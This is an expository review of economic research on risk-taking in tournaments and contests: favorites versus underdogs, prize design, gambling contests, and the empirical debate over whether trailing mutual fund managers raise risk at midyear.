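In *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2001) give one competitor an advantage, either greater ability or a lead. Both competitors again choose high or low risk, and then choose their effort. The competitor more likely to win is the favorite, and the other is the underdog.

Competitors who choose both effort and risk care about risk for two reasons. Risk changes each competitor's chance of winning (the likelihood effect), which gives the favorite a reason to want less of it and the underdog a reason to want more. It also changes how hard both will work (the effort effect), which gives both a reason to prefer the level of risk that lets them work less.

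The effort effect can favor either high or low risk, because more luck reduces effort between near equals but can raise it between unequal competitors. Kräkel and Sliwka show that effort is highest when the total variance equals the square of the gap between the competitors. If each competitor can choose a standard deviation of 2 or 4, more risk always lowers effort when the gap is below about 3.5 and always raises effort when the gap is above about 5.

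Suppose Ann is ahead by 1 unit and Ben has picked large customers. If Ann picks steady accounts, her chance of winning is 58.8 percent, compared with 57.0 percent if she also picks large customers. But steady accounts make the contest harder, which raises her effort cost. With a prize spread of 10, the better chance of winning is worth 0.18 and the extra effort costs 0.14, so she picks steady accounts. With a prize spread of 20, the better chance is worth 0.37 but the extra effort costs 0.55, so she picks large customers. She switches at a prize spread of about 13.

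This is because doubling the prize spread doubles the value of a given chance of winning, but it also doubles effort and therefore quadruples the cost of effort. Kräkel and Sliwka find the same pattern generally. When the prize spread is small relative to the cost of effort, the likelihood effect dominates, and the favorite plays safe while the underdog gambles. When the spread is large, the effort effect dominates, and both make the same choice of risk.

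That choice is high risk when the gap is small. Kräkel and Sliwka conclude that both would choose low risk when the gap is large, which would mean that an underdog could prefer to play safe, but the worked example contradicts this. If Ann is 6 units ahead, their formula predicts that Ben will choose steady accounts once the prize spread exceeds about 133. At that spread, if both choose steady accounts, the predicted effort is about 2 each and Ben's expected payoff is 0.3. If he raised his effort to 8, he would draw level with Ann and have an even chance of winning, worth about 66, at an effort cost of about 32. The predicted efforts are therefore not an equilibrium. More generally, if luck is normally distributed and varies enough to guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium, an underdog who plays safe always loses more from his lower chance of winning than he saves in effort.

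Kräkel's later model deals with rivals who start level but value the prize differently, so one works harder than the other. If risk has no ceiling, the competitor who cares less about winning can always do best by taking as much of it as possible. At moderate risk, he works and wins less than half the time, but with unlimited risk, effort doesn't affect the result, so he can stop working and still win half the time. Oddly, if utility is quadratic in income, the more risk-averse of two competitors chooses the most risk, because he gains less from winning.

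### How a gamble can discourage a rival

Risk can also help a favorite by making the underdog give up. Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008), in *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, show this with a simple game. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each player chooses whether to work, and working costs the favorite less. Only the favorite chooses the level of risk, which applies to both players.

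If both players make the same effort, each wins half the time. If only one works, that player wins 75 percent of the time at low risk and 62.5 percent at high risk. Working therefore adds 25 to a player's expected prize at low risk but only 12.5 at high risk. A player works if that gain exceeds the cost of effort.

| Cost of working (favorite, underdog) | Who works at low risk | Who works at high risk | Favorite's payoff at low risk | Favorite's payoff at high risk |
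|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 24 | Both | Neither | 28 | 50 |
| 8, 60 | Favorite only | Favorite only | 67 | 54.5 |
| 8, 24 | Both | Favorite only | 42 | 54.5 |

The first row shows the effort effect. The favorite chooses high risk so that both can stop working. In the second row, the underdog never works, so high risk could only lower the favorite's chance of winning, and the favorite chooses low risk. In the third row, high risk makes the underdog stop working while the favorite continues, which raises the favorite's chance of winning from 50 to 62.5 percent. Kräkel and colleagues call this the reversed likelihood effect.

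Which effect dominates depends on the size of the prize. With costs of 8 and 24, the favorite prefers low risk if the prize is between 32 and 96, because the underdog would not work at either level of risk. Between 96 and 192, the underdog would work at low risk but not at high risk, so the favorite prefers high risk. Below 32 neither player works, and above 192 both do, so the level of risk makes no difference to either. If the underdog could choose the risk instead, he would pick high risk in all three rows.

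The discouragement result is less general than the other two. It depends here on players being unable to reduce their effort without stopping altogether. Kräkel's model allows any amount of effort, and risk could still help a favorite in it, but under conditions that are hard to meet. If luck is normally distributed and the cost of effort is quadratic, more risk always lowers the harder-working competitor's chance of winning.

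### Competitors who think they are ahead

These competitors all know their own ability. In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto instead study two equally able rivals who each overestimate their own ability. Each believes he has an advantage over the other, knows that his rival believes the reverse, and thinks the rival is mistaken.

In this contest, a sufficiently overconfident competitor gambles less than a rational one, because he behaves like a favorite. Two evenly matched, rational competitors both choose high risk to save effort, as in Hvide's model. High risk would also save an overconfident competitor effort, but he believes he is ahead and that gambling would endanger his lead. If the lead he imagines is large enough, protecting it matters more to him than saving effort, and both competitors choose low risk.

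In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's numerical example, the standard deviations are again 2 and 4, the prize spread is 30 and the cost of effort rises exponentially. Both rivals gamble if each overestimates his output by less than about 0.93 units, and both play safe if the error exceeds about 0.96. Switching to the safe strategy makes them work harder because luck then interferes less with the effect of effort on the result. With an error of 1, their effort is about 1.38, compared with 0.75 for rational rivals. With larger errors, each believes he is so far ahead that he works less, and above an error of about 3.3 both work less than rational rivals would.

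When only one competitor is overconfident, he works less than his rational rival and wins less often. He may take less risk than the rival, but never more. These theoretical results apply to people who overrate their ability and don't cover people who underestimate a project's risk. Jacober and Santos-Pinto also argue that their findings hold when rivals cannot see each other's choice of risk. This is wrong for rational rivals, for the same reason that Ann could gain by secretly switching to steady accounts. Their argument lets the rival's effort respond to a change that the rival cannot observe.

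### What people do in experiments

Nieken (2010), in *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments*, tested Hvide's prediction directly. Pairs of players chose between two levels of risk, saw the overall risk and then chose their effort. They worked less when risk was high, as predicted, but they did not learn to choose high risk to save effort. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, report that about half of the choices were still for low risk after 27 rounds, and that Nieken's players seemed to base their effort on their own choice of risk and ignore their opponent's. That would make the collusion hard to discover, because it depends on each player's risk also reducing the other's effort.

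Kräkel and colleagues tested the three cases in their table with 180 students in Cologne, who each played five rounds. Favorites usually played safe when theory predicted they would. When high risk would have let both players stop working, favorites chose it more often than not, but not by enough to rule out chance. When high risk would have discouraged the underdog, most favorites played safe, contrary to the prediction. The players' stated beliefs suggest that some favorites saw no reason to gamble because they expected the underdog to give up anyway. About half of the favorites who had chosen low risk expected the underdog not to work, and about half of the underdogs did not work.

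Andersson and colleagues ran a larger experiment in Copenhagen with 237 people in 79 groups of three. Each person's result was a random number between −50 and 50. Participants could pay to raise the average by up to 30 points (effort) and to widen the range by up to 30 points at each end (risk). Raising the average or widening the range by x points cost x²/20 kroner. The groups played five rounds under each of four prize schemes, each with prizes totaling 360 kroner (about $61), and then five more under a scheme drawn using participants' rankings of the four. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round.

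| Prizes for 1st, 2nd and 3rd | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted widening | Average widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |

People bought significantly more risk when the winner took everything than under any other scheme. The difference was only 0.7 to 1.7 points, because they also bought risk under the three schemes where theory predicts none. Some of that buying looks like error, since purchases of risk fell as participants gained experience, and people who did better on a test of careful reasoning bought less, except when the winner took everything.

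The experiment by Andersson and colleagues supports at most half of Hvide's prediction, although they conclude that his concern about risk-taking is justified even when risk is costly. Competitors paid for risk to win a single top prize, but they did not work less under that scheme. The experiment also did not test Hvide's mechanism, in which competitors choose high risk first so that they all work less afterward, because participants chose effort and risk at the same time. Participants had a different reason to gamble, since each had to beat two rivals and lost nothing by finishing last instead of second.

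People who put in more effort on average also bought more risk, with a correlation of 0.29, so they did not generally treat risk as a substitute for work. Andersson and colleagues suggest that both may come from a desire to win. They warn that an organizer who removes the most erratic competitors may also lose the most productive ones.

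## How the number and size of prizes change risk-taking

Even when nobody is ahead, the value of a gamble depends on how many competitors win a prize.

### The share of competitors who win

Suppose a thousand equally able salespeople have independent, normally distributed sales, and the top 10 percent get equal bonuses. A salesperson then needs sales about 1.28 standard deviations above the average to earn a bonus. If one salesperson doubles her standard deviation, that cutoff is only 0.64 of her new standard deviations above the average, and her chance of a bonus rises from 10 to about 26 percent. If the top 90 percent get bonuses, the cutoff is equally far below the average, and the same change lowers her chance from 90 to about 74 percent.

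In the first contest, an ordinary year doesn't earn her a bonus, so she gambles, as a trailing competitor would. In the second, an ordinary year is good enough, so she has reason to play safe, as a leader does. Her incentive switches when exactly half of the competitors win, because the cutoff is then the average, and a symmetric gamble is as likely to take her below it as above it.

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* shows that these strategies are dominant, or best whatever the other competitors do. If everyone else in the 10 percent contest doubles their standard deviation, the cutoff rises, and a salesperson who does not double theirs wins a bonus only about 0.5 percent of the time. If everyone doubles it, each salesperson again has a 10 percent chance, but the firm's sales are less predictable.

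The advice to bet differently from the others also reverses when more than half of the competitors win. Suppose the other salespeople sell similar products, so their results have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. A salesperson who sells something unrelated, with the same average and standard deviation, wins a bonus about 23 percent of the time when the top 10 percent receive one. When the top 90 percent receive one, she wins about 77 percent of the time and would do better selling what everyone else sells.

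### When competitors choose the shape of the gamble

The switch at one half depends on gambles being symmetric. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that equally able competitors can choose any distribution of results with a given average, as long as no result is below zero. Competitors then never take the most or the least risk possible. In equilibrium, each competitor's expected prize rises in a straight line with his result, up to the highest result that anyone aims for. If it curved upward somewhere, competitors would gain by gambling between results on either side of the curve, and their gambles would straighten it.

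The table applies their formula to ten competitors who each average 100.

| Number of equal prizes | Highest result anyone aims for | Median result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 206 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 81 |
| 9 | 111 | 111 | 23 |

With a single prize, most competitors end up with almost nothing and a few do extremely well, whereas with nine prizes, most finish slightly above average and a few do very badly. As the share of competitors who win a prize rises past one half, the gambles change from having a long upper tail to having a long lower tail, but competitors do not suddenly stop gambling at any point. Results become more dispersed whenever the prizes become more unequal, and also whenever another competitor enters and the number of prizes stays the same.

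Risk-taking depends on how much each prize exceeds the prize for last place. Suppose three competitors whose results average 100 compete for prizes of 7, 2 and 0, and the organizer moves 1 from first place to last, making the prizes 6, 2 and 1. The prizes look more equal, but the amounts by which the top two exceed the last have changed from 7 and 2 to 5 and 1. First place's share of the total excess therefore rises from 78 to 83 percent, and the highest result that competitors aim for rises from 233 to 250.

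Fang, Ke and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory, where participants built their own distributions on a screen. Participants chose a long upper tail when rewards were concentrated at the top and a long lower tail when only the worst performers lost out. Adding competitors without adding prizes made the chosen distributions more dispersed. Increasing the field and the number of prizes by the same factor did not have the predicted effect on dispersion, though results did cluster more, as predicted.

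### Gambling on bets that lose on average

In those contests, gambling leaves a player's average result unchanged. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, study contests in which gambling lowers it. One of their examples is a casino tournament, in which players pay to enter, receive equal stacks of chips and bet them against the house. The player who finishes with the most chips wins the prize, and the chips have no other value. In the model, each player's stack rises and falls at random until the player decides to stop or the stack reaches zero, which puts the player out. Players can see only their own stacks.

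Suppose two players start with 100 chips each and can bet one chip at a time, with a 49.25 percent chance of winning each bet. If neither bets, they tie and each wins the prize half the time. But if only one bets, he can continue until he has either 101 chips or none, and he reaches 101 and wins the prize about 97 percent of the time. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to refuse to bet, even though every bet loses chips on average.

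Feng and Hobson (2016) note in *Gambling in contests with random initial law* that, in equilibrium with fair bets, each player's final stack is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twice the starting stack. A player who starts with 100 chips can produce this distribution by picking a secret number between 0 and 100 at random and playing until they win or lose that many chips. Against a rival who does this, a final stack of 120 wins 60 percent of the time and a stack of 60 wins 30 percent. The chance of winning is proportional to the stack, so no fair bet can improve it as long as the stack stays below 200.

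When bets lose on average, better odds can lead to larger total losses. Two players with 100 chips each lose about 3.8 chips on average if they win 48 percent of their bets, but about 8.6 if they win 49.5 percent. With the better odds, they lose less on each bet but play for much longer. Seel and Strack conclude that a contest is a poor way to pay people who invest other people's money when good investments are scarce. If pay instead rose in a straight line with the final value, the players would stop betting at once.

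Here too, a player who starts behind takes more risk. If one player has 100 chips and the other has 50, the player with 50 bets until he has either 100 chips or none. If he reaches 100, he then follows the same strategy as the other player. He goes broke before reaching 100 half the time if the bets are fair, and about 82 percent of the time if he wins only 49.25 percent of them.

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested the two-player model with 240 students in Maastricht. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 four times a second, and chose when to stop it. In the contest, the student with the higher number won a prize. In a second task, each student played alone and won the same prize with a probability equal to their final number divided by 30, capped at 1. Because the number fell on average, the best strategy in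 the second task was to stop at once. The table gives averages for the last five rounds of each task.

| Chance of a step up | Predicted final number, contest | Actual, contest | Actual, no rival (prediction: 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.54 | 14.69 | 14.24 |
| 47% | 13.71 | 12.86 | 12.73 |
| 33.75% | 14.53 | 14.70 | 14.36 |

The contest results follow the predicted pattern, with the largest losses at the middle odds. But the students gambled almost as much without a rival, and at the worst odds they lost slightly more than in the contest. The experiment therefore does not show that the contest caused the gambling. Embrey and colleagues suggest that some students enjoyed gambling.

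### Which prizes produce which results

An organizer who cares about the players' results can change how they gamble by dividing the prize money differently. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, work out the best way to divide a fixed budget in the Seel-Strack model. The table shows what their formulas imply for ten players who start with 100 chips. The bets are again unfavorable, winning 49.25 percent of the time.

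| Who shares the prize money equally | Average, fair bets | Best, fair bets | Fifth place, fair bets | Average, losing bets | Best, losing bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 100 | 526 | 22 | 46 | 146 |
| Top seven | 100 | 143 | 126 | 90 | 111 |
| Top nine | 100 | 111 | 110 | 98 | 103 |

Nutz and Zhang prove that the prize scheme that produces the highest average result depends on the odds. If the bets lose on average, the organizer should pay everyone except the last-placed player equally, so that players stop early. If the bets gain on average, the organizer should give all the money to the winner, because players then keep betting for longer. The gain has to be small, or players would never want to stop. With fair bets, the division of the money does not affect the average.

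Winner-take-all is always the best scheme for getting the highest possible first-place result, even when bets lose on average. In the example, the average player loses more than half of his chips under winner-take-all, but the best final stack is 146, compared with 103 when the top nine are paid. The organizer gains from the luckiest player's run, and most of the losses fall on players whose results do not affect the first-place result.

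An organizer may also care about the result at a lower rank. For instance, a website that auctions advertising space may collect a share of the second-highest bid. With fair bets, the best way to raise the second-place result is to pay the top two equally, while raising the fifth-place result among ten players works best when the top seven are paid.

Nobody knows his rank when he stops, so prizes for lower ranks can raise the expected fifth-place stack. With fair bets, a player's final stack is proportional to the prize he can expect with that stack. A player who finishes fifth could easily have come sixth or seventh with the same stack, so prizes for those ranks also raise the stack at which he stops. Paying only the top five would give an expected fifth-place stack of 117, compared with 126 when the top seven are paid. When bets lose on average, the best scheme may add a smaller prize to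 the equal ones. In one of Nutz and Zhang's examples, there are five players and the goal is to maximize the expected second-place stack. The top two each get 41.6 percent of the money and third place gets the rest.

### Steeper prizes and effort

Prizes also affect how hard people work. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) study equally able competitors for whom each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. They find that making the prizes more unequal always reduces effort, as does adding competitors or scaling up the contest.

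As in Nalebuff and Stiglitz's contest without luck, competitors choose effort at random and expect a payoff of zero. Each competitor's average cost of effort therefore equals the average prize, however the organizer divides the money. More unequal prizes make competitors choose more extreme levels of effort, either very high or close to zero. Varying effort this way costs more than a steady effort with the same average, so average effort must fall to keep the average cost unchanged.

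Suppose three competitors compete for prizes totaling 30, and effort e costs e²/2. If the winner takes everything, effort ranges from 0 to 7.75 and averages 3.87. If the top two get 15 each, effort ranges from 0 to 5.48 and averages 4.30. The average cost of effort is 10 in both cases.

*Choosing your own luck* shows that this discouragement disappears if competitors can gamble freely on their output, as long as output cannot fall below zero. They no longer need to randomize their effort, because a gamble spreads out their results at a lower cost. In the example, all three make the same effort of 3.16 under either prize scheme, and steeper prizes only make them gamble more. Effort costs each of them 5, leaving an average of 5 from the prize money, so the freedom to gamble reduces effort under both schemes. If gambling has even a small cost, the discouragement returns.

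For other cost curves, steeper prizes can raise average effort. *Choosing your own luck* considers effort costs that rise at a decreasing rate, and costs that switch once between rising at an increasing rate and rising at a decreasing rate. In each case, winner-take-all gives the highest average effort when competitors can gamble freely. So an organizer needs to know how effort costs rise and whether competitors can change their risk before deciding how steep to make the prizes.

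### When the division of the money makes no difference

In one kind of contest, an organizer can divide the budget among the ranks above last place in any way without changing what competitors do. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) study this kind of contest in *Search Contests*. Competitors pay a fixed cost for each attempt, such as building a prototype, and can make as many as they like. The quality of each attempt is random and independent of the others. Each competitor decides when an attempt is good enough to submit, without seeing what other competitors have found.

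In equilibrium, everyone uses the same standard, and the chance that an attempt meets it is

c / (average prize − last-place prize),

where c is the cost of an attempt. With three firms, a budget of 30, nothing for last place and a cost of 1 per attempt, the chance is 1 in 10. Each firm makes ten attempts on average, and together they spend the whole budget. This is true whether the winner gets 30 or the top two get 15 each.

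Every firm keeps trying until it meets the standard, so an attempt that only just meets it is sure to finish last. An attempt that meets it by an unknown margin is equally likely to finish in any position, so its expected prize is the average prize. The prizes above last place affect the decision only through that average. A larger last-place prize makes firms accept a lower standard, because it rewards even the worst submission.

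The result therefore depends on unlimited attempts at a constant cost. Suppose each firm can build only two prototypes and may submit the better one. Some firms then run out of attempts before meeting the standard, and a submission that only just meets it can beat them. The expected prize for that submission depends on how the organizer divides the money. When the winner takes everything, firms build a second prototype unless the first is in the top 15 percent. If two firms share the prize, with the same budget and cost, the first prototype only has to be in the top 33 percent for a firm to stop there.

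Competitors in this model also cannot make an individual attempt riskier. They can only choose how selective to be, whereas players in the Seel-Strack model control the whole distribution of their results by choosing when to stop.

### When an organizer wants variance

Variance is useful to an organizer who needs only the best result. If the quality of ten design entries is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best one averages about 115. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to about 131, so the organizer would accept a fall of up to 15 points in mean quality in exchange.

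The Rainhill Trials of 1829 were a contest of this kind. The Liverpool and Manchester railway held them to find the best locomotive design. As *Choosing your own luck* recounts, *Cycloped* was fairly predictable because a horse powered it. *Novelty*, a new type of locomotive, could have been exceptionally powerful or failed completely. The winner, *Rocket*, combined several recent innovations. The railway could accept a few failures because it needed only one good design.

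Such an organizer sometimes does better with fewer competitors or less intense competition. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, two competitors are best if attempts are unlimited, whatever the distribution of quality, because each additional competitor makes all of them less selective. Larger fields can be better when attempts are limited and exceptional results are far above the rest, because each new competitor adds chances of finding one. *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), a study of commercial logo contests, finds that more intense competition leads designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but that heavy competition makes them stop investing in new designs.

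Risk-taking is a pure loss for an organizer who depends on everyone's results if the gambles lower the average, as when Ben gives up sales for a better chance at the bonus. Investors who dislike risk are worse off even if the average stays the same. Fang, Ke and colleagues base the distinction on how much the organizer values each competitor's result. A wider spread of results helps if that value rises faster at higher results, as it does when only the best few entries count, and hurts if it rises more slowly.

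Risk-taking can also be a problem when a contest is meant to identify the ablest person. If a firm is choosing whom to promote, a lucky gamble can make a weaker candidate look like the best one. Fang, Ke and colleagues report that Fang and Noe (2022) studied candidates of unequal ability and found that less competitive promotion rules reduce risk-taking and can make the firm more likely to promote the right people.

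## Mutual fund managers at midyear: the finding and how it was measured

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and invests it in stocks or other assets. Because funds publish their returns, an outsider can calculate how well each one does and how much its results vary. Since the 1990s, economists have used these records to study whether managers who are behind at midyear take more risk in the rest of the year. They disagree, largely because a fund's risk can change for reasons unrelated to its ranking.

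### Why a fund's year resembles a contest

In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business, finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe managers' incentives. Most funds pay their management company a percentage of their assets, typically 0.25 to 0.60 percent. Investors send most of their new money to funds with high past returns, while funds with poor returns keep roughly the money they have. If a company charges 0.5 percent a year on a $1 billion fund, a high ranking that attracts another $200 million raises its annual income from $5 million to $6 million, while a low ranking barely reduces it. The flow-performance relationship (how much new investor money a fund receives at each level of past performance) therefore gave companies a convex payoff in the data of that time.

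Fund managers often face a similar scheme. In Brown and Starks's example, a manager who finishes the calendar year in the top quartile of comparable funds gets a bonus of a full year's salary. A manager in the second quartile gets half a year's salary, and one in the bottom half gets no bonus, whether just below the median or in last place.

Suppose a fund needs to finish 5 percentage points above the median to reach the top quarter. Its manager is 10 points below the median at midyear, and the fund's relative return over the rest of the year has a standard deviation of 5 points. The manager can then expect a bonus of about 1 percent of salary. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to about 11 percent. For a manager who is 10 points above the median, the same change lowers the expected bonus from about 91 to 77 percent of salary.

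### The midyear finding

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this prediction on 334 growth funds, which mainly seek rising share prices. The published abstract gives the period as 1976 to 1991, but Brown and Starks write in their own summary that they analyzed 1980 to 1991. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, also give 1980 as the starting year.

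Brown and colleagues treated each calendar year as a separate contest. They ranked the funds by their return from January to July, and called those above the median winners and those below it losers. They then divided the standard deviation of each fund's monthly returns after July by the standard deviation for January to July. A ratio of 1.2, for example, means volatility rose by a fifth. Jans and Otten (2005) explain in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* that July was a natural cut-off because managers could revise their strategies in the month after the second-quarter rankings came out.

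Finally, Brown and colleagues sorted the funds into a two-by-two table by whether their return and their risk ratio were above or below the median. If rank were unrelated to later changes in risk, each cell would hold about 25 percent of the funds. The table shows the result for 1989 to 1991, when the pattern was strongest.

| Position at midyear | Risk ratio above the median | Risk ratio below the median |
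|---|---|---|
| Trailing funds | 31.22% | 18.78% |
| Leading funds | 18.78% | 31.22% |

About 62 percent of trailing funds had an above-median risk ratio, compared with 38 percent of leading funds. In 1980 to 1982, the pattern ran slightly the other way, with only 22.43 percent of the funds in the upper-left cell. The significant result for the whole period came from the last six years. Brown and colleagues attributed the strengthening of the pattern to the growth of the industry and closer attention from investors. They also found a stronger pattern among small and new funds.

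They checked whether the result depended on their choices by moving the cut-off between April and August and by comparing only the top and bottom quarters. They also left out December, when managers may buy recent successes to make their year-end portfolios look better. In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Melton, Zorn and DeFusco say the result for growth funds holds across cut-offs. They found little support for it when they applied the same method to global and international funds from 1989 to 1997, and some tests on international growth funds pointed the other way.

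The table compares funds only with one another. If markets become calmer after July, trailing funds may all reduce their risk and still have higher ratios than leading funds. The 31 percent share also does not measure how much any fund's volatility changed.

### Measuring risk from what funds own

Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison looked at funds' portfolios as well as their returns. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, a 1995 working paper that appeared in a journal in 1997, they first estimated the flow-performance relationship for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992, letting the data determine the shape of the curve. The estimated shape gave some funds a reason to raise risk late in the year and others a reason to lower it, depending on their returns so far.

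They then compared the stocks that each fund held in September with those it held in December. They measured tracking error against the stock market, which is the variability of the difference between a fund's return and the market's return. Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009), in *Mutual Fund Risk*, explain that this method uses past returns to estimate how the stocks vary, and keeps those estimates fixed while the portfolio changes.

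Suppose a fund divides its money equally between two stocks. The differences between their returns and the market's are independent of each other and have standard deviations of 10 and 40 percentage points. The fund's tracking error is 20.6 points. If the manager moves to 20 percent in the first stock and 80 percent in the second, the tracking error rises to 32.1 points. A turbulent autumn would not change either figure.

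Using funds' holdings to measure risk, Chevalier and Ellison found that funds changed their risk between September and December in line with the incentives they had estimated. Goriaev and colleagues report that when Chevalier and Ellison calculated risk from monthly fund returns instead, they found the opposite, with funds that had better results early in the year raising their risk more.

### Daily and monthly returns

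If returns are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from six monthly returns is typically off by about 30 percent, compared with about 6 percent for one calculated from 125 daily returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, therefore used daily returns, covering 230 American stock funds from 1985 to 1995. He got results like those of Brown and colleagues when he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, but the pattern disappeared when he used the daily returns directly.

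Busse attributed the difference to autocorrelation, the correlation between a fund's return on one day and its returns on earlier days. Suppose a fund's daily standard deviation stays the same all year, but the correlation between consecutive days' returns rises from zero to 0.2. Gains and losses within a month then cancel out less often, so the monthly standard deviation rises by about 18 percent and the fund appears riskier in monthly data. If this happened more often in trailing funds, it would look like risk-shifting, in which managers change the variability of their results because of how they are rewarded.

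In *Yet another look at mutual fund tournaments*, Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2005) disputed the advantage of daily data. According to Jans and Otten, the 2005 paper found that tests on monthly returns are less sensitive to autocorrelation than tests on daily returns. Daily data still measure each fund's volatility more precisely, but Busse's result alone doesn't show that the monthly pattern wasn't real.

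### When many funds hold the same stocks

Goriaev and colleagues (2001) raised a different objection, about correlation between funds. If many growth funds own the same technology stocks, and those stocks do badly in the spring and become volatile in the autumn, the funds may all fall into the trailing, higher-risk cell together.

The usual test does not account for this possibility. Its statistic is 16N(f − 0.25)², where N is the number of funds and f is the share of funds in that cell. If funds' results are independent apart from a few shared market influences, a value above 3.84 occurs by chance 5 percent of the time. Because the statistic grows with N, the test counts 400 funds with nearly identical portfolios as 400 separate pieces of evidence.

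Goriaev and colleagues repeated the test on 811 American growth funds from 1976 to 1994, splitting each year at the end of June. They then simulated 10,000 sets of returns in which funds moved together as much as the real ones did, but no manager responded to rank. The table shows how often chance would produce a departure from 25 percent at least as large as the one in the real data.

| Period | Share of funds trailing, with above-median risk ratio | Probability by chance, usual test | Probability by chance, correlated funds |
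|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 14.06% | Below 0.01% | 7.0% |
| 1987 | 31.00% | 0.01% | 24.5% |
| 1991 | 34.82% | Below 0.01% | 3.9% |
| 1993 | 18.75% | Below 0.01% | 18.5% |
| 1980–1991 | 26.86% | 0.01% | 22.2% |
| 1976–1994 | 25.01% | 97.7% | 98.8% |

The usual test finds significant risk-shifting in every year from 1987 to 1991 and a significant opposite pattern in four other years. After the correction, only 1991 is significant at the 5 percent level, and one such year in 19 is about what chance would produce.

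Goriaev and colleagues conclude that the evidence for risk-shifting disappears, but managers may still have responded to their rank. The corrected probability for 1980 to 1991 is about what the usual test would give with 270 independent observations, though the data contain 2,865. A test with so few observations could easily miss a modest effect.

Jans and Otten's study of British funds has the same problem. It covered up to 422 funds a year from 1989 to 2003 and found no consistent pattern over the whole period. From 1989 to 1996, trailing funds raised their risk more than leading funds at four of the five cut-off dates. From 1997 to 2003, leading funds raised theirs more at four of the five. Jans and Otten suggest that managers of leading funds learned from the 1996 study to expect their rivals to gamble, and took more risk to stay ahead. They included funds with different investment styles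 to reduce the correlation between funds, but still used the usual test, so shared movements in stock prices could explain both the first pattern and its reversal.

### How sorting by return also sorts by risk

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified another way the two-by-two table can show risk-shifting when there is none. Ranking funds by their first-half returns also tends to separate risky funds from safe ones. Funds with unusually high or low risk then tend to move back toward the average (reversion to the mean). Schwarz calls the resulting error a sorting bias.

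Suppose there are 100 funds whose managers don't look at the rankings. In the first half of the year, 50 funds have a standard deviation of 10 and 50 have a standard deviation of 20. In the second half, each fund's standard deviation moves halfway toward the average of 15. The less volatile funds rise to 12.5, a risk ratio of 1.25, and the more volatile funds fall to 17.5, a ratio of 0.875.

If the market rises in the first half, volatile funds tend to gain more than calm ones. Suppose 35 volatile funds and 15 calm ones finish in the top half, leaving 35 calm funds and 15 volatile ones in the bottom half. All 35 calm funds then count as trailing funds that raised their risk.

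| Market in the first half | Calm funds trailing | Volatile funds trailing | Share of all funds trailing, with above-median risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 35 | 15 | 35% |
| Stays flat | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| Falls | 15 | 35 | 15% |

The rising market produces an apparent effect larger than the one Brown and colleagues found in their strongest years, although the 35–15 split is only an illustration. The falling market produces the opposite pattern. Schwarz argues that earlier studies disagreed because of this bias.

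A fund's risk can revert to the mean without any plan to change it. Cullen and colleagues point out that a fund full of volatile stocks will usually replace the ones it sells with less volatile ones, because most other stocks are less volatile than its own. Errors in measuring volatility have the same effect, because a fund whose first-half figure is too high by chance will probably have a lower one in the second half.

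Researchers can correct for this by comparing funds that had the same risk in the first half. In the example, calm funds have a ratio of 1.25 whether they are leading or trailing, so the apparent effect disappears. A regression that includes first-half volatility makes a similar comparison, because it estimates the effect of rank with that volatility held constant. Karoui and Meier (2015) show in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* that this removes most of the bias, and they consider it as suitable as Schwarz's more complex correction.

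After applying his own correction for the sorting bias, Schwarz still found that trailing managers raised their risk in the second half of the year. The effect did not depend on how the market had done in the first half. This is evidence that managers were responding to their rank, because the sorting bias changes direction with the market.

### Separating trades from falling stocks

Even a correct comparison of funds' volatility cannot show that managers caused the change. A stock that has fallen tends to become more volatile. One explanation is that the company's debt is now larger relative to the value of its shares, so investors consider the shares riskier. A fund that owns many such stocks will have a poor first half and a volatile second half even if its manager makes no trades.

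Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, looked for this effect in 5,565 actively managed American stock funds from 1991 to 2010. They found that, among funds with the same first-half volatility, the change in monthly standard deviation was 0.06 percentage points lower for each tenth of the midyear ranking that a fund stood higher. The effect was small, since the average standard deviation was about 5 percent. Leading funds raised risk more in the 1990s, but trailing funds did so after 2000.

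They then ran the same test on 570 index funds, whose managers have little freedom to gamble because they follow a fixed list of stocks. The corresponding figure was 0.95 points, much larger than for active funds. For individual stocks, which have no manager, it was 0.49 points. Because the test also shows apparent risk-shifting in index funds and single stocks, it is poor evidence of what active managers intend.

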